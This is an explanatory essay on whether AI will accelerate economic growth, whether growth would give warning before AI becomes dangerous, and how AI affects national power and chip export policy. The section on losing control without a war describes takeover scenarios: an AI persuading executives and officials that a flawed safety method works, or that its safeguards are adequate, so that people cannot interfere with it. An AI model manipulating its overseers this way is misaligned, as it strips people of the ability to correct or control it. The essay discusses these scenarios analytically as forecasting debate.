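Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call tasks like the plumbing weak links. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes. Then

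output after ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Below one, every task is essential. Software is about 2 percent of GDP, so with σ at 0.5, infinitely productive software raises output by only 2 percent. If AI took over cognitive work worth a third of GDP, and σ were 0.3, output would rise by about 19 percent (the paper's draft has 18).

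The answer is very sensitive to σ. If σ were 0.75, output would more than triple. The formula also leaves the displaced workers idle, because it holds the output of every other task constant. If they and their equipment moved to the remaining tasks and were just as productive there, the exponent would be 1 ÷ (1 − σ) and output would rise by 78 percent. Over ten years, that would add about 6 percentage points to annual growth, compared with 1.8 points for a 19 percent gain. The full 78 percent is too optimistic for the first decade, because many office workers would be less productive at first in jobs such as plumbing, but 19 percent is probably too low for the long run.

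Jones and Tonetti also built a model in which automation leads to new ideas, and new ideas to more automation. They based it on American history since 1950, when they think most productivity growth came from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. If AI continues the pattern of the whole private economy, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. In the model, income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If 3 percent of tasks always do, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent, the rate at which they assume people improve.

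The historical estimates rest on asking ChatGPT's research tool to judge which tasks machines had taken over and when, which the modelers call a heroic measurement. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) raises more serious objections to the forecasts. In the model, new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the profits are. The model also doesn't allow AI to improve AI in particular, or firms to add digital workers, as they now seem able to do in software engineering. Coey concedes that suggesting these changes is far easier than building a model that includes them.

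Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post, forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, mainly because its author expects automation sooner. The slower of the two forecasts looks hard to defend if AI can already act as a digital programmer, but nothing in Coey's list eliminates the remaining human tasks. How soon those tasks disappear depends largely on robotics.

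### If machines can do everything

In today's economy, doubling the number of machines does not double output, because there are no extra people to work with them. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, conclude that full automation of production would remove this limit and raise growth dramatically, since machines could then make more machines. In the simplest case

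output = A × K

growth = s × A − d

where K is the number of robots, A is what each produces in a year (measured in new robots), s is the share of output that goes into building more, and d is the share of robots that wear out. If each robot can produce the equivalent of one new robot a year, society invests 20 percent of output and 5 percent of robots wear out, the economy grows by 15 percent a year. If a better design doubles A, it grows by 35 percent.

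Robots that could also do research would keep improving their own design, so the growth rate itself would rise. The argument therefore depends on AI doing physical work and science as well as office work. Without good robots, physical tasks remain a weak link, and without automated research, the level of technology, A, rises only as fast as human researchers can raise it.

Trammell uses biology to get a sense of the upper limit on growth. Some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, and he sees no reason to think evolution has found the fastest method. An octopus egg is far less developed than a working adult, so this is a poor guide to how quickly factories could build robots, and he accepts that natural resources would eventually run short. But growth could be fast at a much lower rate of replication, since robots that doubled in number every year would bring growth of 100 percent.

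Full automation does not guarantee a high growth rate. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, consider the possibility that AI never adds more than nine times the existing input to any task. Output could then rise at most tenfold, even if AI did everything. At 30 percent growth a year, a tenfold rise takes less than nine years, but if it takes fifty years, growth averages only 4.7 percent a year. They still think explosive growth is plausible, and that it could happen even if people keep some critical jobs.

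Trammell puts tentative odds on all this. He gives one chance in three that something in fixed supply, such as beaches, historical artefacts or the human touch, keeps growth from ever rising more than tenfold. Even if everything is automated and no such bottleneck appears, he gives one chance in four that growth peaks at less than ten times today's rate, so

1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2

Ten times today's growth rate is 20 to 30 percent a year, which is roughly Cotra's threshold for transformative AI. So even Trammell, who has shown that GDP could miss a transformation, thinks growth is about as likely as not to pass that threshold. He also notes that a government could remove some of the bottlenecks by banning people from renting beaches or paying for human services, which would make GDP growth explode but leave people worse off.

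### Telling a real slowdown from an artefact

Suppose that in 2040 AI does a great deal of the world's work and GDP is growing by 3 percent a year. A useful check would be to repeat Whelan's exercise and calculate growth at both old and new prices. If both gave about 3 percent, the figure would not depend on the choice of prices. A wide gap would show that some products had become much cheaper and more plentiful, but not that this mattered much to anyone. Trammell gives the example of a car that runs on caviar, combined with a cheap way of making caviar. GDP at old prices would soar, though life would be much the same.

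Workers' share of income would be more revealing. If human tasks are the bottleneck, the people who do them are scarce, and their pay should be a large part of national income. In Trammell's examples machines do everything, so nearly all income would go to capital. These shares are calculated from nominal incomes, so a bad deflator cannot distort them. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab already tracks capital's share.

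Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, propose tracking the income that goes to AI capital and how fast the cost of renting that capital falls. They warn that national accounts currently mismeasure both, partly because firms get much of their AI through the cloud, which blurs the line between investing in equipment and buying a service.

Statisticians could also track physical quantities, such as how many homes builders finish, how long patients wait for treatment and how many hours people work, without combining them into one number. If these improved rapidly while GDP growth stayed at 3 percent, the problem would lie in the index. Trammell and Riedel both suggest energy use as a measure of the economy's physical scale, but it is less useful here because Turner's duelling law firms would use a lot of electricity to no benefit.

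There is already a little evidence of this. According to Fortune (2026), Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics found that output in the American information and communication industries was rising while employment fell, and concluded that AI was contributing a lot to productivity. Weak links would produce a boom in one part of the economy with little effect on the total, but so would the early years of any new technology. If weak links are the reason, work that AI cannot do, such as home care or rewiring old buildings, should become steadily more expensive compared with everything else. If that work also became cheap and GDP still grew by only 3 percent, a human bottleneck would no longer be a good explanation.

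## Would danger arrive before growth does?

Slow GDP growth would be reassuring if it showed that AI was still too weak to be dangerous. Christiano expects growth to accelerate before AI is powerful enough to take control from people, which would give governments some warning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, thinks the danger will probably come first.

### Christiano's case for a warning

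Researchers use the word takeoff for the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having overwhelming influence. As AI Impacts, a research group, explains, Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years requires growth of

2^(1/4) − 1 ≈ 19% a year

World output now takes about 25 years to double, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, so even a "slow" takeoff would mean growth nearly seven times as fast as today's.

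Christiano argues that a worse version of a technology is usually easier to build than a better one, and that a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would be almost as useful. Companies would therefore be selling very capable AI, and growth might already have reached 50 percent a year, before anyone built an AI that could double output in a year. He expects the gap to last for years. He regards nuclear weapons as the biggest exception, since a bomb with slightly too little uranium does not produce a slightly smaller explosion.

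History offers some support. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without having first doubled over a period four times as long. It found one case between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. But estimates of output that far back are little more than guesses, and no earlier technology could do research on its successor.

Smooth progress in AI does not guarantee a slow takeoff by this definition. A reply to the post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* works through the case in which AI is a perfect substitute for people:

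world output = human output + AI output

Suppose human output stays at 1 and AI output triples every year. World output first doubles in a single year when AI output grows from 1 to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that year began, AI output was only about 0.01, so the total almost doubled over those four years, from 1.01 to 2. Ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling.

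Tripling is close to the fastest steady growth in AI output that still gives a slow takeoff, though. If AI output grew eightfold a year, world output would double in the year that AI output went from 0.17 to 1.33. Over the previous four years, it would have grown by only 17 percent, or about 30 percent with ordinary growth included. Takeoff would be fast by Christiano's definition, even though AI had improved at a steady rate.

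### Kokotajlo's reply

Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) argued that what matters is the point of no return, after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. It could come years before any catastrophe and would probably be a period rather than a single day. The slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe would be one way to reach it.

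Faster growth and the point of no return would both be effects of more capable AI, but after different delays:

growth accelerates = date AI can do enough useful work + time for it to spread

point of no return = date AI can do enough harm + time for the harm to become irreversible

Suppose AI that could transform the economy exists by 2030 but takes six years to spread. More dangerous AI arrives in 2033 and pushes people past the point of no return within a year. This happens in 2034, two years before growth accelerates, even though the useful AI came first, as Christiano expects. If the useful AI had spread in two years instead of six, growth would have accelerated in 2032, and people would have had two years' warning.

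Kokotajlo accepts that either danger or growth could come first. He argues that anyone who treats growth as a warning needs to show that growth and danger require similar capabilities and follow them after similar delays, and nobody has shown this. This argument is hard to dispute, but his further claim that danger will probably come first depends on whether gaining power takes less capability or time than transforming an economy.

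Danger might require fewer skills than growth, since an AI could be very good at politics or military planning but unable to do plumbing. It might also arrive while AI was still expensive. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a human-level AI costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. To replace an office worker who costs $40 an hour, it would have to become 250 times cheaper. If prices fell ten- to thirteenfold a year, the rate cited earlier, that would take a little over two years. A government could afford it long before then, because running it day and night at the original price would cost about $88 million a year.

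Gaining power can also be quick. Kokotajlo points out that Cortés conquered Mexico in two years, while transforming the world economy would require designing new products, building factories and displacing established companies. Christiano has replied that companies could develop and deploy AI products much faster than past technologies. Consumer adoption of chatbots supports his view, but chatbots can spread without new factories and have so far added little to growth.

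### Losing control without a war

In Kokotajlo's view, an AI could bring about a point of no return without an army, because it would only need to stop people from interfering with it. For example, a company might build an AI using a safety method that does not work. Some executives and officials would already believe the method works, so the AI could help them win the argument against the researchers who want more safeguards.

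People could also use AI to shut out their critics, even if the AI had no goals of its own. AI-generated persuasion could make public debate so unreliable that governments could no longer agree on what to do. Rival states could keep their best AI secret, and it could change the balance of power without ever being sold. Research tools could also improve so fast that something dangerous appeared before companies had deployed the inventions of the previous few years.

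These scenarios come without probabilities, so listing many of them does not show that danger will come first. But one of them exposes a weakness in Christiano's definition. In it, a government takes over the country's main computing centres and builds the $10,000-an-hour AI, which persuades officials that its safeguards are adequate. People pass the point of no return. Because the AI is still too expensive to transform the economy, world output later doubles over four years before it doubles in one. Takeoff therefore counts as slow, even though the faster growth comes too late to serve as a warning.

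The definition can also fail in the other direction. Weaker AI might alarm everyone for years before it had much effect on output, and growth could then jump from 3 percent to 300 percent. Kokotajlo would therefore judge takeoff by the conditions before the point of no return: whether smaller failures had given people a chance to learn, whether people took the risk seriously, and how widely advanced AI was spread among projects. These conditions matter more than a growth rate, but they are much harder to measure or bet on.

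### How much automation would be enough?

There are far more ways to make money with AI than to take over the world with it, so at least some extra growth would probably come before a takeover. Kokotajlo replied that growth would accelerate noticeably only after AI had automated an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30 percent. He thought AI could plausibly do enough by then to make at least one point of no return possible.

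Whether that is right depends on how many skills such a route requires. Suppose AI has acquired a random 30 percent of all skills, and a route needs three particular ones. The chance that AI has all three is

0.3³ = 2.7%

With 20 independent routes of this kind, the chance that at least one is open is 42 percent. If each route needs five skills, that chance falls to 5 percent. Real skills are neither random nor independent, but the example shows why people with different ideas of what a takeover involves can reach opposite conclusions from the same 30 percent.

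The 30 percent figure may be too high. In Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, American growth passes 5 percent with AI doing only 12 percent of the work. But their scenarios assume that AI takes over the work within a few years. In their extreme scenario, AI does 30 percent of the work and raises GDP by 32 percent. If that gain took twenty years instead, it would add only about 1.4 percentage points to annual growth, and AI could reach Kokotajlo's 30 percent without any dramatic change.

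### Conquest before industrial growth

Kokotajlo cites the European conquest of much of the world as a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. World output did not start growing much faster until around 1850. He argues that if AI resembles a sped-up industrial revolution, something comparable to those conquests could happen before growth accelerates.

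A reader of another version of the essay, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, objected in the comments that growth was already unusual by 1700. The reader's evidence was population, which is a rough guide to output in that period because income per person changed slowly.

| Population growth, % a year | 1000–1500 | 1500–1700 | 1700–1820 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
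| Spain | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| World | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.41 |

Even 0.14 percent a year was fast by earlier standards. At that rate, a population doubles in 500 years and would have grown about 4,000-fold from 5000 BC to AD 1000. The usual estimates for that period are closer to 50-fold.

Kokotajlo answered that he had chosen 1700 because an observer could first have noticed the change around then, and that the point of no return had already passed by that time. But he said the exchange had persuaded him that the precedent was weaker support than he had thought.

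The precedent is strongest for Spain, which conquered Mexico and Peru while its population was growing hardly any faster than before. Even perfect statistics on Spain would have given the Aztecs little warning of the conquest. But European diseases made conquest much easier by killing a large part of the population of the Americas, and it is unclear what the equivalent would be for AI.

### When regulation holds back growth

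Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that AI could cause human extinction, gave another reason for danger to come first when he debated Christiano in 2021. He argued that laws and bureaucracy hold back much of the economy more than a shortage of intelligence does. Scientists can design a vaccine in about a day, but getting permission to sell it takes years. AI that translates perfectly would not open borders to migrants, and AI that could build houses would still need planning permission. Yudkowsky therefore expected world GDP to stay close to its trend until an AI that could ignore the rules suddenly killed everyone.

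Christiano replied that there is plenty of room for AI to improve factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and computer chips. Some governments might forbid this, but he thought it unlikely that all of them would. This is a good answer to the claim that growth would not accelerate anywhere, but it doesn't guarantee that world output would double in four years. Suppose only one country, with a fifth of world output, allowed AI to transform its economy, while output elsewhere stayed constant. For world output to double, that country's output would have to grow sixfold, or by about 57 percent a year for four years. Growth of 30 percent a year there would be extraordinary but still too slow to meet Christiano's test. Kokotajlo agrees that GDP in the most advanced country would be a better signal than world output.

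Regulation might hold back growth without preventing people from preparing for AI's risks. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"*, a short post, suggests that the rules keeping AI out of housing probably wouldn't stop researchers from using it to make AI safer. A world with ordinary growth could then have powerful tools for reducing the risk, which is much of what people hope to gain from a slow takeoff.

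### Watching share prices instead

Kokotajlo thinks the market value of the leading AI projects is a much better signal than GDP, because it can rise before anyone has deployed the technology widely. Even if output has not changed, an investor who sees a 10% chance that a company will be worth $20 trillion should value that chance at about $2 trillion today, before allowing for interest and risk.

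He still doesn't consider share prices a great measure, since some of his objections to GDP also apply to them. A secret government project has no share price, and an AI can be dangerous without being profitable. Investors also have little reason to mark down a company's shares for the risk of extinction, because no investment would pay out if everyone died. A rise in AI share prices could therefore show that powerful AI was coming, but not whether people could control it.

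### The evidence from 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic released its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. These organisations could use it to secure their software. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates that Mythos Preview could complete about half of tasks that would take a person 87 hours, while Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had the same success rate on tasks of about 12 hours. A review by Epoch AI found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, but it was unclear how much better the model was in practice at finding them.

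Anthropic built Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release, before AI had any clear effect on national output, as Kokotajlo would expect. This is partly because caution delays growth, since a company that withholds a model gives up the sales. But Mythos Preview followed years of weaker models that millions of people used, and Anthropic recognised the danger in time to restrict it. Those facts fit Christiano's view better than the idea that dangerous AI would appear without warning.

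Research inside Anthropic was speeding up too. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI contributed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the speed-up to AI. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how researchers analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when they include other companies' models.

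National accounts would not show this kind of acceleration directly. They generally value a company's own research at cost, so a laboratory that doubles its progress on the same budget adds the same amount to GDP as before. AI's effect on American productivity is still small, so GDP could be a very late warning if faster research does lead to dangerous AI.

Share prices and revenue gave a much earlier signal. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate so far in 2026. Together with more than $1 trillion of planned data centres, this makes it hard to argue that powerful AI is developing out of sight. As Christiano expected, weaker AI has been valuable and has attracted enormous investment.

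However, these growth rates exceed the threefold rate at which his definition starts to fail. Revenue is not the same as output, and eightfold annual growth would be very hard to sustain as AI became a large part of the economy. But if AI output did keep growing that fast, world output would double in one year without first doubling over four, even if AI revenue had been large and public for years.

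A slow takeoff is also hard to reconcile with superintelligence within a few years. Suppose world output first doubled within a single year in 2029. Takeoff would be slow only if output had already doubled over a four-year period, the latest being 2025 through 2028. If output grew by about 3 percent in each of the first two years, it would have to grow by 37 percent in both 2027 and 2028. Unless AI that powerful arrives later, growth is unlikely to give the warning implied by Christiano's definition.

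Nothing in this record shows that people have passed a point of no return. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed low catastrophic risk, although METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could still withhold a model, and METR could publish its disagreement. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported the findings the day they came out, so the public could learn of the speed-up while there was still time to respond.

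The speed of research inside AI companies should give an earlier warning than GDP because it is closer to the source of the danger, but it is much harder for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The redactions are commercially reasonable and may be a good safety precaution, but they leave governments and the public relying on a summary of the evidence they would most need to see.

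## Technological lead or wide adoption: which decides national power?

Faster research at Anthropic could make the United States more powerful, but how much more depends on whether rivals catch up and who puts the results to use. Aschenbrenner thought that if AI improved fast enough, a lead of only a few months could be decisive. Ding, a political scientist, argues in RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* that Americans are preparing for the wrong race. Many people in national security expect a sprint that ends when one country builds AGI, while Ding expects a "diffusion marathon" in which countries spend decades working AI into their economies.

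### Ding's theory and Japan's challenge

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argued that adopting general-purpose technologies, such as steam power, electricity and computers, throughout the economy matters more to a country's rise as a great power than inventing them first. A few people can make a breakthrough, but thousands of ordinary businesses can use it only if they can hire engineers who understand it. Ding therefore focuses on how broadly a country trains its engineers.

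Japan never overtook the United States, although its companies dominated several of the most advanced industries in the 1980s, including consumer electronics. The theory that countries rise by dominating such industries implies that it should have. *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply from Ding, summarises his explanation that computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy, where universities trained a broad base of programmers, and that American productivity boomed in the 1990s.

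David Kang, one of the reviewers, thought Japan's failure had simpler causes. Japan had far fewer people than the United States and, in Kang's view, grew complacent and put off economic reforms. Ding replied that power depends on both the size and the efficiency of an economy, and that Japan's challenge was real. In the early 1990s, Japan's GDP reached 71 percent of the American level, and its GDP per person about 85 percent.

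Those two figures do not fit together. Japan had about half as many people, so 85 percent of American GDP per person would give it only 43 percent of American GDP. The 71 percent presumably uses market exchange rates, while the 85 percent adjusts for Japan's high prices. On Beckley's measure, which multiplies GDP by GDP per person, Japanese power relative to American power was then

at market exchange rates: 0.71 × 1.42 ≈ 1.0

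adjusted for local prices: 0.43 × 0.85 ≈ 0.36

Japan had either already caught up with the United States or had about a third of its power, depending on the measure. Population explains why Japan's economy stayed smaller, but not why American productivity sped up in the 1990s while Japan stagnated. The case is good evidence that dominating advanced industries is not enough. It is weaker evidence that computers explain the divergence, because Japan's stock and property bubble burst at about the same time.

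If Ding is right, much the same policy serves both economic and geopolitical goals, because wide adoption raises productivity, which raises GDP per person and, over time, national power. In testimony for the US Senate's intelligence committee, Ding (2023) argued that measures of diffusion can predict long-term growth better than measures of innovation.

The United States is ahead of China in AI adoption per person. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites Microsoft's November 2025 estimate that 26.3 percent of working-age Americans used AI, compared with 15.4 percent of working-age Chinese, although China had 2.6 times as many users. But in the Census Bureau survey behind *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, only 18 percent of American firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and 57 percent of those used it in three or fewer parts of the business.

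Ding's theory also implies a long wait between a technology's invention and its economic effects. In an interview that climateerinvest's *China vs. USA* (2026) reprints in part, Ding said that electricity began to raise American productivity only four decades after the first dynamo. Daniel Drezner complained that this leaves politicians with little to do, since a change in the balance of power would begin decades before anyone saw it. He also pointed out that nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose.

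Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen asked whether AI might differ from earlier technologies because it could drive its own spread. Factories needed trained engineers to install electric motors, but AI might do much of its own installation. Adoption could then take years instead of decades, and a broad base of human engineers would matter less.

### Could one country outgrow all the others?

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers a world in which machines do all the work and build more machines, so that growth keeps accelerating. If two economies both grow by 3 percent a year, their relative size never changes. Forethought instead supposes that an economy's growth rate rises with its output:

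growth rate = k × output

output after t years = starting output ÷ (1 − k × starting output × t)

If the leading country produces 60 percent of world output and k is 0.0005, the leader initially grows at 3 percent a year and everyone else at 2 percent.

| Year | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69 |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86 |
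| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98 |

In year 30 the leader is growing at 30 percent a year and the others at 5 percent. The formula gives the leader infinite output shortly after year 33, so growth would have to slow before then. But by that time the leader would dominate the world economy without having attacked anyone.

Which economy leads depends on which countries trade with each other. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output. If the other countries traded with each other, they would act as one economy with 75 percent and outgrow the United States. A country or trading bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world. Forethought notes that the United States and its allies together already have that much.

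Forethought also thinks the United States could get there alone. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 percent. (The American share is 25 percent, so it cannot rise eightfold, but if American output rose from one third of the rest of the world's output to eight thirds, the share would be 73 percent.) But Britain is an awkward precedent because other countries copied its technology and some overtook it.

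No country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Forethought supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third, which would leave the leader's share unchanged. The leader could also withdraw gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to get a better deal. But after a sudden end to trade, the leader would keep its share only if its losses were proportionally no larger than everyone else's. If the leader in the table fell to a third of its output while the others fell only to a half, each side would produce 20.

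The objection Forethought finds most convincing is that followers can copy the leader's technology. Inventing a technology is hard, but a rival can hack a laboratory, take apart a robot or train its own model on the answers of an American one. Much of the new production would probably also take place abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. An American AI might teach workers in a German factory to build robots, which would then build more robots in Germany.

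To prevent this, the American government would have to block many profitable sales. That would lower American GDP while raising the American share of future world GDP, so economic and geopolitical reasoning would lead to opposite policies. Forethought thinks a large, well-coordinated effort might succeed, most likely one by a group of allies trying to outgrow authoritarian countries, but is unsure whether it would. A country or alliance that succeeded might make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space, which far exceed those on Earth. For example, less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth.

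### RAND's simulations

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models a race between a leader and a follower in which the follower can copy. There are gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how much they use it and how much hardware they have. (Each gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the two.) While hardware is plentiful and the initial head start has ended, two equations govern the race:

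yearly change in quality gap = a × quality gap + b × use gap

yearly change in use gap = c × quality gap − d × use gap

Here b is how much a country improves its AI by using it, c is how much improvements in AI increase its use, and d is how quickly the follower catches up in use. If the follower can copy the leader's AI, a is negative and the quality gap tends to close. If better AI speeds up the leader's own research enough to outweigh copying, a is positive and the gap adds to its own growth.

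When a is negative, the gaps still widen if b × c is greater than |a| × d. For example, if a is −0.2 and d is 0.2, |a| × d is 0.04. With b and c both at 0.1, b × c is 0.01 and the follower catches up. With both at 0.3, it is 0.09 and the leader pulls away, even though its technology keeps leaking. Hardware adds another feedback loop, in which the richer country buys more chips, uses more AI and gets richer still.

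Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, giving the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and drawing the uncertain inputs at random from wide ranges. In 21 percent of the simulations, the follower was on course to catch up. In 51 percent, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's, which requires the leader's income to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. In the remaining 28 percent, the gap was widening, but the leader's income was only about 30 percent higher on average after 20 years. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but had little effect on how often the follower caught up.

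These percentages reflect Sytsma's choice of ranges more than they reflect the world. He drew *a* evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so it was positive in about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs, and a positive value is enough to make the gaps widen. About 78 percent of those runs (1,942) ended with a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5 percent (82) of the roughly 1,500 runs in which *a* was negative. The outcome therefore depends mostly on whether AI research speeds itself up faster than rivals can copy it. The upper limit of 0.5 rests on guesses, including that the leader keeps a quarter of the extra speed that AI brings to software research.

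Sytsma's simulations also cannot fully test Ding's theory, because the follower can catch up with the leader but never overtake it, and the leader starts ahead in both the quality and the use of AI. In Ding's account of history, the country with the most advanced industries can lose to one that uses technology more widely, as Germany lost to the United States when the latter overtook Britain.

Sytsma also simulated what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. A moderately strong campaign to restrict the leader's chips and supply chains prevented a 100-fold gap in only 6 percent of cases when a was positive. It prevented one in 68 percent of the other cases, although that figure comes from only about 80 runs. Acting earlier generally helped. US chip controls differ from this scenario because the United States is the leader and wants to hold back the follower.

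### Selling chips to China

American policy on chip exports to China has changed direction several times. Becher explains in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the Trump administration halted AI chip exports in April 2025, then three months later let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip designed to meet American export limits. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could also sell China the much more powerful H200.

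In July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official who oversees export controls, told Congress there had been "minimal exports" of Nvidia's H200 AI chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China was cautious too. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the first deliveries came in August, after Chinese chipmakers had taken over much of the market. American licences reportedly allowed each buyer up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

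On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules for data centres abroad. Chinese companies that could not legally buy the best Nvidia chips had been able to rent time on them in other countries, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. Exporters will need a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to companies in restricted countries, including China. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the rule also requires licences for five further countries. The rule takes effect after 90 days, in February 2027, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026).

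The commercial case for selling chips to China is that Nvidia earns money to spend on research and Chinese companies stay dependent on American technology. Ding warns in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter, that controls may push China to develop its own advanced chips. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, China has time to do so. The security case against selling is that China's supply of chips limits how many AI systems it can run now. If two companies each received 100,000 H200s, which have about the same raw computing speed as H100s, the chips would add roughly a tenth to the Chinese capacity that Epoch AI estimated for the end of 2025.

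A GDP calculation captures only part of the commercial case. Suppose Nvidia sells $10 billion of chips to China and pays $3 billion to foreign manufacturers:

change in American GDP = $10 billion − $3 billion = $7 billion

If an American company bought the same chips for a data centre, investment would rise instead of exports, and GDP would again rise by $7 billion. Banning sales to China therefore wouldn't lower this year's GDP if other buyers would take every chip Nvidia can supply, but could lower it by up to $7 billion if Nvidia has chips to spare. Either way, the calculation leaves out where the computing power ends up, which is what the security case is about, and the sales that American companies might lose years later if China built a competitive chip industry.

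### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

In June 2026, the US government applied export controls to AI models themselves. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used them to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and its public version, Claude Fable 5, which returned on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026). The Brennan Center (2026) described the order as a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5, but Anthropic took both models off the market.

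Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) attributes the government's decision to security fears. Critics objected mainly to how the government carried it out. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result an arbitrary, after-the-fact licensing system, but notes that Anthropic itself thought the government should be able to block unsafe models. An executive order that month had promised a voluntary framework, but OpenAI soon limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad.

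The withdrawal lasted 19 days. If foreign customers had been spending $20 million a day on the two models and bought nothing in their place, American exports would have fallen by

19 × $20 million = $380 million

or about 0.001 percent of a year's GDP. Customers who switched to another American model would have reduced even that. What American businesses pay for AI is an intermediate cost, so their missing payments would lower GDP only if those businesses produced less.

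The calculation would omit any cyberattacks that the withdrawal prevented and any security flaws that went unrepaired because defenders also lost access. It would also omit the damage to trust. A German manufacturer that had planned to rebuild its factory software around Fable 5 would have learned that Washington could switch the model off overnight. If the manufacturer chose a Chinese model as a result, the loss to American GDP would come later and be hard to trace to those 19 days.

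The episode shows that the government can block sales of American AI, as Forethought's scenario requires. But the ban lasted less than three weeks, and the government was also trying to approve chip sales to China faster, which falls far short of a coordinated campaign to stop copying.

### What would favour each theory

The United States currently leads China in both computing capacity and the share of people who use AI, so American success would not show which lead mattered. Countries that are ahead in one but behind in the other would be better evidence. Ding's view would be supported if a country with no leading AI laboratory adopted foreign models widely and its productivity grew faster than America's. It would be weakened if productivity gains stayed in the countries with the best laboratories even after others had adopted AI just as widely.

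The gap between the best American and Chinese models matters most for Sytsma's argument. If AI speeds up AI research faster than rivals can copy the results, the gap should keep widening, even when Chinese developers know which methods worked. The speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic is not enough to show that the gap will widen, because Chinese laboratories can also use AI in their research. If the gap stayed at a few months while both countries sped up, that would be evidence that copying can keep pace. Chip controls complicate the comparison because they could also widen the gap by limiting Chinese developers' computing power.

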